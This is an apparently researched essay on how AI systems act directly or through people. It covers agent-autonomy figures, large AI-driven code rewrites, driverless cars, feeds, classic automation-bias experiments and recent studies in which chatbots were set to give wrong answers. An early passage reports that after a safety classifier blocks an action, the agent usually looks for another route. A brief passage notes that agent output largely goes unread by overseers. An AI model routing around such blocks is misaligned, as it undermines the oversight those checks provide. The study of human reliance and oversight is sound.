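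Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or supply technical details it lacked. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from checking each step to monitoring the agent's work as a whole. That is plausible, although experienced users may also take on harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

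On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans so that an automated classifier checks each action, lets safe ones through and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After a block, Claude usually looks for another route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In late October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. The agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A large group of users has therefore moved from approving drafted actions to letting an agent act, and figures from before August 2026 probably overstate current human involvement.

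### Agents that act in software

The broadest evidence on what agents do is an analysis of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which the company published in February 2026. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Human involvement was more common in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code (87%), than in complex ones, such as writing a compiler (67%).

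Anthropic judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Its example is an email to a customer, which combines direct action with influence on a person. The agent sends the email itself, but most of what follows depends on the customer who reads it, much as the effects of the agent's forum post in the Meta incident depended on its reader.

Claude itself classified each call to produce these figures, and Anthropic could not tell whether some actions were real or simulated. Anthropic also could not see later reviews by its customers, so the true share with human involvement may be higher than 73%. Counting individual calls gives extra weight to long coding jobs, in which an agent edits files hundreds of times.

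Some of those jobs are now very large. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days to translate about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. To read the original code in that time, one person working eight hours a day would have to read about 100 lines a minute, which is too fast to read carefully. GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in Engineer's Codex. Most of the work was driven by one engineer, backed by a team, who estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

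Whether such projects count against the premise depends on what "anything happens" means. The agent changes hundreds of thousands of lines before anyone reads them, but those changes affect users only when somebody releases the new version. Engineers at Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, likewise leave Claude to work alone and then receive finished pull requests, sets of proposed code changes that a person accepts or rejects. The person still approves a drafted action, but the draft is now a night's work instead of one command, so the reviewer has more to understand and fewer places to step in.

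By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long each employee would need to read everything their agents produced in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through less than a tenth of that week's output.

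Much of that text is presumably working notes and code, which an engineer can check by running tests. Employees also build tools to keep track of their agents, and Hochstein mentions some who have one agent review another's output. They may then act on the review without seeing the original work. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (2026) reported that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. At Anthropic, most output probably goes unread, but people still decide much of what the agents do next. Few other workplaces rely on agents this much, though the company suggests its experience may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere.

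### Cars, warehouses and laboratories

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI controlling physical equipment in public. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, after 15 million rides in all of 2025. The number has probably grown since. The passenger chooses the destination and the software drives. Remote staff can offer guidance when a car meets something unusual, but the software still makes the decision, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement where AI advises a person.

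Warehouses use far more machines. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, and introduced an AI model to coordinate the fleet, which it expected to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. General-purpose models have also begun to be used for this kind of work. In one group of API calls that Anthropic analysed, agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, some or all of which may have been simulated. The group scored 4.8 out of 10 for risk, among the highest in the data, but only 2.9 for autonomy, which suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions.

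By count, physical uses of AI look tiny beside chat. According to UNU's summary, ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or over 40,000 for each Waymo ride at the February rate. A ride and a message are hardly comparable, though, because every ride puts passengers and pedestrians at some risk of injury, and the car makes steering and braking decisions throughout that nobody could review in time.

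### Recommendation feeds

A social media feed fits none of the four classes neatly. An algorithm ranks and shows the posts without anyone's approval, as an agent would. But the ranking has effects only if people watch, share, buy or believe what they see, so a feed works through people by the definition used for chatbots. Feeds reach more people than chatbots do, and Facebook alone had over three billion monthly users by 2023. Including feeds would greatly strengthen the case that AI acts mainly through people.

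A feed's influence is harder to measure than an adviser's. The user hasn't asked a question and there is no single answer to accept or reject, so a follow rate has no obvious meaning. The user also cannot see which posts the algorithm left out. Researchers can still change the algorithm and observe what people do. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

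The algorithm therefore had a much clearer effect on how people spent their time than on what they thought. But the experiment lasted only three months, and the users' friends kept the ordinary feed, so it could not test what would happen if a whole country switched.

### How the answer depends on the unit

The claim that AI today acts mainly by influencing people holds comfortably if one counts users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared ChatGPT use with Codex use. Codex can edit files and run commands on a user's behalf. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and they had access to its usage data. The first column of figures covers the 28 days to mid-June 2026. The second gives the share of output tokens, the units in which models produce text, each about three-quarters of a word.

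| | Active users who used Codex | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

According to The Next Web, Codex had about five million weekly users at the time, and a fifth of them were not developers. Even in organisations, fewer than one in five users went beyond chat. OpenAI was the only one where nearly everyone had adopted the agent.

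The premise also holds for messages in ChatGPT. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. Many of those tools only gather information, as a web search does, but even if every tool use counted as a direct action, nearly four-fifths of turns would have produced only a reply for the user. Extending this result to all AI use would require knowing how much traffic passes through APIs, where one program may call a model thousands of times an hour without any conversation.

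Measuring use by output tokens gives a different answer, as the table's last column shows. In individual accounts, fewer than one user in a hundred used Codex, but it produced about a sixth of all output tokens. The average Codex user in these accounts generated at least 20 times as much text with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. In organisations, Codex produced most of the output. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that nearly three-quarters of business customers' messages to agents concerned coding or running systems and other agents, so most of this use was not advice.

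Measured by computing, the premise that AI acts mainly by influencing people fails for OpenAI's business customers if Codex's output counts as direct action. That assumption somewhat overstates direct action, because about 40% of Codex turns in the June week used no tool and people reviewed some of the code before release. The result for individual and business customers together depends on each group's total output, which can't be calculated from these shares.

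Monetary value is even harder to measure, because token counts are a poor guide to what an output is worth. OpenAI concedes that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little. Anthropic found in its June report that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. When people used Claude for work, building an app took at least 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation, but an explanation that keeps a small firm out of a bad loan may be worth more than the app. The GitHub rewrite replaced perhaps a year or two of a team's work for $120,000, which suggests that the value of direct action is already large. However, a few such cases can't establish a total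 for either route.

The broader claim is about consequences, which the usage figures cannot establish. They do not show which of an agent's edits mattered, or what people did after receiving advice. If 49% of 2.5 billion daily messages ask for information or advice, ChatGPT alone answers about 1.2 billion such requests a day. Those answers would change about 1.2 million decisions a day if one in a thousand affected what somebody did, but only about 1,200 if one in a million did.

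## Early experiments with automated aids in cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists first studied how people use a machine's output in experiments with autopilots, alarms and simple decision aids. These aids followed fixed rules and had little in common with a language model, but they suited experiments because researchers could control when an aid failed and every event had a right response.

### Bainbridge's ironies

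Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a factory process or a flight deck can make the human operator's job harder. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner, and has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally.

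The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run plants by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have.

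Monitoring an automated machine is also difficult. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also ask operators to check the decisions of computers that were installed because they decide faster and more accurately than the operators do, so even an attentive operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

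Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice. The paper is an argument based on earlier studies and anecdotes. In one anecdote that counts against the argument, operators at an automated plant switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

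Later work supports the main concern. Strauch's 2017 reassessment, also called *Ironies of Automation*, considered the problems still unresolved. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) described a study that found that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations.

### Missed failures under constant reliability

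Before anyone had measured poor monitoring well, NASA's system for collecting aviation incident reports already had a category for "complacency", meaning a lack of vigilance that came from wrongly assuming all was in order. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether an automated aid could cause complacency.

In one experiment, 24 adults completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The researchers warned participants that the routine was imperfect and told them to catch any faults it missed by pressing a key within ten seconds.

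For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of faults, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well at first, then diverged. After 40 minutes, people with the variable routine were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, gives average detection rates of 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the variable-reliability group.

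The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose routine missed seven faults in every 16 monitored about as poorly as people whose routine missed two. The researchers suggested that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and stop re-examining it if it keeps behaving the same way. That could be right, but with only 24 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

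*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. Participants detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They often missed failures when they had two other tasks, though they could evidently recognise them.

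### Airline pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, tested airline pilots, who might do better than students and volunteers with little at stake in a simulation. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. In simulated flights, they missed about 55% of the automation failures that the system did not signal. Pilots also shut down an engine after a false fire warning that their other instruments did not support.

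The researchers told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is weaker evidence because careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so their accounts of how they decided are hard to rely on.

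The study had no group that flew without the automation, so it shows that trained pilots miss things but not how many they would have missed anyway.

### The same task with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

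Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups saw the same gauges, so the lack of an announcement from the aid was enough to change what people did. This is direct evidence that people's actions can depend on a machine's output, though in a very simple setting. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

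People without the aid outperformed people with it on the events where the aid failed, but not on the task as a whole. The published abstract omits this distinction. The figures for the 12 failures can be calculated from the other two rows.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
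| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students made about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 occasions when it failed. They would have been better off without it if an error on one of those 12 occasions did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. If people kept responding at the same rates, the gain would also disappear once the aid failed on about one event in five.

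Students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Their general doubts about the aid did not lead them to check individual cases often enough.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for automation bias:

- **Saving effort.** Following the aid is easier than checking the instruments, so people use it as a shortcut.
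- **Treating the machine as an authority.** People give its output more weight than other evidence, even when they have seen that evidence.
- **Spreading responsibility.** People treat the aid as a colleague and do less themselves, as members of a group often do.
- **Limited attention.** A busy person's attention goes to the tasks that need constant action and away from the one that seems to look after itself. The person may never decide to stop checking.

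Parasuraman and Manzey defend the last of these. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap, and attention is central to both. A person may fail to look at a gauge, or look at it without taking in what it shows. As long as nothing goes wrong, neglecting the gauge has no cost, so the habit grows. The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Training | Heavier workload | A second person |
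|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Helps if it makes checking easier or seem more worthwhile | More errors | Fewer errors, if that person has time to check |
| Authority | Helps if people see the machine fail | Little change | Helps only if that person is less impressed by the machine |
| Responsibility | Helps if people come to feel answerable | Little change | Little help, or more errors |
| Attention | Limited help | More errors | Little help if that person is also busy |

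The evidence on workload mostly supports explaining reliance by effort and attention rather than by simple belief in the machine. In the 1993 experiments, the effect of constant reliability disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. If they had simply believed whatever the machine indicated, they should have missed failures then too. But a heavier load does not always make people rely more on a machine. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 report in which operators let a computer do most of one job when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

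Skitka tested the authority explanation more directly by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft in trouble. The computer advised turning off engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. In each of 18 versions of the case, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the nearest airport made no difference.

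Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check the other instruments, and less because they check them and then side with the computer. The result counts against a general preference for machines. But the students had no other work to do, and the experimenter gave them both readings and exact reliability figures, which people rarely have. The students also differed in ways the average didn't show, with some leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

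In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. Pairs did no better than people working alone, although two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The responsibility explanation predicts this result, but it also fits the attention explanation, because the experimenters gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems. A partner whose only job was to watch the gauges might have helped.

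The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students given the ordinary training, which told them they *could* check the aid, followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told they *must* check it followed 3.31, and those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59, about a third fewer than with the ordinary training. None of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

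Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which they find in both novices and experts. Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". The difference between the two kinds of error also makes sense, because a wrong instruction from the aid can remind a trained person to check, but a missing one cannot. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that the word "over-reliance" can suggest a single fault that training would cure, when several mechanisms may be involved.

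The evidence for the responsibility explanation is otherwise mixed. Students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered the question after the task, when those who had relied on the aid most had the most reason to say so. Telling pilots they were accountable had not reduced their errors.

Attention explains more of these results than the other explanations do, but it is harder to square with performance on the other tasks. If people stop watching the gauges because they are concentrating on other work, they should do that work better. But the constant-reliability group was no better at tracking or fuel management than the variable group. Skitka's students tracked no better with the aid than without it, and did not find the task easier either. The aid may have freed too little attention to improve tracking,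 or that attention may have gone elsewhere.

### Clinical decision support

Hospitals were using similar aids by then, to interpret heart traces, mark suspicious areas on scans and warn about prescriptions. In a 2012 review, *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt searched 13,821 papers from healthcare and other fields and included 74. Most research found that decision support improved performance overall, as Skitka's aid did. But when the advice was wrong, it raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with no advice. If clinicians working alone would get 20% of such cases wrong, they would get about 25% wrong with the bad advice. In studies that recorded answers before and after the advice, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

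These effects are much smaller than the jump from 3% to 41% among Skitka's students. The measures differ, and so does the difficulty of the work. A needle in the red zone is easy to see, so nearly every miss in Skitka's experiment came from not looking. People make many errors on difficult scans even without a computer's advice, which leaves less room for bad advice to add more.

The review found that workload, complex tasks and time pressure made automation bias more likely, which again fits an explanation based on effort and attention. Its possible remedies included training, emphasizing accountability, and design changes such as showing how confident the system is or giving information instead of a recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey are less hopeful about training, though the two positions may be compatible, since a remedy can reduce errors without preventing them. More recent medical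 trials have also found that wrong advice from AI makes doctors less accurate.

### What carries over to language models

Researchers now apply the idea of automation bias to AI generally. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. People who know that an aid makes mistakes can still fail to check it, especially when they are busy, and this probably holds for AI too. The error rates from the early experiments do not carry over, because they depend on the task and on how easy checking is.

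Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate. A tenant who doubts a chatbot's explanation of a break clause has to read the lease and perhaps some housing law, and may still be unsure. If people rely on machines to save effort, they are likely to check less when checking takes an hour instead of a second. For many questions people ask chatbots, there is no source known to be accurate, and some questions have no correct answer.

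Language models also give reasons, whereas the cockpit aid only announced an event and told the student which button to press. A written explanation gives the reader a chance to spot a bad step, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The early experiments could not test either effect. Skitka found that people had no general preference for the computer, but that computer gave no reasons, so the authority explanation may deserve more weight with chatbots than with alarms.

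Another difference is that a model can answer one legal question well and fail on another that looks just like it. In the 1993 experiments, participants monitored better when reliability varied, but they could see each fault that the routine missed, because a pointer moved off centre. A person who never finds out that a chatbot's answer was wrong gets no such warning, so irregular errors may not keep them alert.

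Bainbridge ended by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, so someone with a week to decide on a lease is in a better position than a pilot with a fire warning. Supervising an AI agent is closer to working in a control room, because it involves long runs of harmless requests and an occasional dangerous one. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous requests less often late in a session.

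## Laboratory experiments with wrong AI advice

Newer experiments use chatbots and other AI advisers instead of the cockpit aid. Researchers again plant wrong answers in the advice, which lets some of them compare how well people do with good advice, bad advice and no advice.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

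A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o model appeared alongside each puzzle. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it.

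| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Follow rate, where people consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Participants' accuracy was 39.5 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Which answer the chatbot gave was random, so its answer must have caused the difference. This strongly supports the premise that people's actions vary with the content of an AI's output, although participants here only typed a number into a survey.

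People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who said they trusted AI consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

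Shaw and Nave interpret these results as cognitive surrender. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person deliberately hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. Across the three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the puzzle right 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1%.

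They count every case in the 73.2% as surrender, but the experiments recorded people's answers, not how carefully they had thought. Someone might work on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrive at 10 cents, ask the chatbot and see the same figure. That person has made a mistake and had it falsely confirmed, but hasn't given up on thinking. Such cases are probably common, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own.

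### What the 80% means

The follow rate of 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, which they did 52.8% of the time. They therefore consulted and followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798). The 42% is the fairer figure to compare with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because their aid gave them every instruction without being asked.

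Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people would have got many of those puzzles wrong without it. People got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong without a chatbot and 68.5% wrong with a wrong chatbot available, so it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the chatbot made no difference to puzzles on which nobody consulted it, then out of every 42 puzzles on which people followed a wrong answer, they would have got about 28 wrong anyway.

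The chatbot was right about half the time, so average accuracy with access to it was about 51%, more than five points above the 45.8% that people managed alone. A less accurate chatbot would have helped less. If *p* is the share of puzzles it gets right, people with access do as well as people without it when

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8

which gives *p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%. People could thus have had a chatbot that was wrong almost two-thirds of the time and done no worse on average. The threshold is so low because a right answer from the chatbot added 25.2 points, while a wrong one took away only 14.3. People who get most puzzles wrong by themselves have more to gain from advice than to lose.

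This calculation assumes that people would treat a much worse chatbot the same way, which is doubtful if they could see its mistakes. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. That's true when each error loses one point on a test, but a tenant who gains a little from good advice on nine leases could lose far more from bad advice on the tenth.

### Time pressure and rewards

In Study 2, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which showed how they did alone. About half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. But people with the limit did not consult the chatbot more than people with unlimited time, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Using the chatbot may not have seemed much faster, because asking it and reading its reply also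 takes time.

In the pooled analysis, time pressure did make it harder for people to correct the chatbot. When hurried people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected that answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time. In another 13.8% of cases, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

Study 3 tested whether people would follow wrong advice less often if they had an incentive to be accurate. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice.

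| Puzzles answered correctly | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Average with the chatbot | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it. The scores without the chatbot also suggest that people who are willing and able to solve a problem themselves need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it. A wrong chatbot lowered scores by 11.7 points among people without rewards and by 18.7 points among people with rewards, who had more right answers to lose. On average, the chatbot raised scores by about seven points without rewards but did not raise them with rewards. A chatbot must be right more than 31% of the time to help people without rewards, and more than 53% of the time to help people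 with them.

These comparisons are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also combined money with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Money gave people a reason to check, and feedback let them discover that the chatbot made mistakes.

### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

The best response to many questions is to admit that one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film and the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. They chose details unlikely to appear in online text, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly. Participants could decline to answer any question.

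In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The AI's answer appeared automatically in Study 4, but participants in the other studies had to ask for it.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
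| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 3, people who had neither AI nor money at stake got 28% of questions right, answered "I don't know" to 32% and got 40% wrong. With the AI, people got 87% wrong. "I don't know" answers fell by 30 percentage points and right answers by 17, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

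Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 among people without the AI and 75.9 among people with it. With money at stake, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. People with the AI answered 10% of the questions correctly, or 17% with money at stake. Their confidence would have been reasonable if the AI had been right about three-quarters of the time.

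Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline questions more often, but less so when they had the AI. Study 3 did not support the second part of the prediction. Money raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without the AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with money at stake also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. At 10 cents a question, their scores in Study 3 still amount to an average loss of about 36 cents with the AI and 3 cents without it.

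People asked the AI about roughly 90% of these questions when no money was at stake, whereas participants in Shaw and Nave's study consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. This is probably because people can solve a puzzle about the price of a ball themselves but have no way to work out the colour of a turtle they have never seen.

### Checking an AI's figures

Many jobs now involve reviewing AI output that someone else requested. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and marked the figure next to each one as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

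The experiment varied three conditions at random. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made rejecting it more work. Some saw three wrong AI figures at the start, and others saw three correct ones. Some could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth of participants.

Having to enter the right figure, rather than only tick a box, made people reject fewer figures, and they let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer figures that were right, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for those who ticked a box). The extra work would still be harmful in a job where a missed error is worse than a needless correction.

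The type of error mattered much more than any of the three conditions. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. People spent about 55 seconds on each table whether the AI's figure was right or wrong, so they do not seem to have looked more closely when the error was difficult. The experiment had no group working without the AI's figures, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the figures caused.

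The bonus had no clear effect on the emissions figures, whereas rewards made a large difference with the puzzles and a modest one with the film questions. One explanation is that money helps only where people can find the right answer by trying harder. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 22 points even without the chatbot, but money alone raised it by at most five points on the film questions. Extra effort is also little use to someone who doesn't understand the emissions rules. However, the emissions bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, and only the puzzle experiment combined money with feedback.

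### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether people follow any adviser who sounds sure. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, they showed 80 faces to 295 people and asked whether each was a real person or a synthetic image. Each face came with a prediction. Half of the participants believed the predictions came from other people, and half believed they came from an AI. Both sets of predictions were right exactly half the time.

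The supposed source of the predictions made no significant difference. Participants agreed with wrong predictions on 17.9 faces out of 40 when they thought an AI had made them, and on 16.7 when they thought people had. They agreed with right predictions on about 30 out of 40 in both groups.

Participants agreed with an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions, a follow rate of 45%, but here too they would have made most of those errors without the AI. People in an earlier study classified such faces correctly about 67% of the time without guidance. At that rate, participants would have misclassified about 13 of the 40 faces on their own. The AI's wrong predictions therefore added about five errors, and its right ones prevented about four. Overall accuracy was 66%, almost the same as without guidance.

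Participants were also poor at reporting how much they had used the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. Those who said they had not used it agreed with it on 43.5, slightly more than the 40 expected from someone who ignored it.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found in *Trust and reliance on AI* that merely knowing advice came from an AI caused people to follow it, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. An earlier outline of the project, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), describes the game they used. An investor decides whether to give a partner a sum of money. The researchers triple the sum, and the partner either keeps it all or returns half. In one round, the investor receives advice based on the partner's past decisions.

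If the sum is $10, the investor ends up with $15 or nothing, so investing makes money on average only if the partner returns the money more than two-thirds of the time. An investor whose partner has usually kept the money has good reason not to invest, whatever the adviser recommends. Klingbeil and colleagues report that following the AI often led to inefficient results for the investor and undesired effects on other people.

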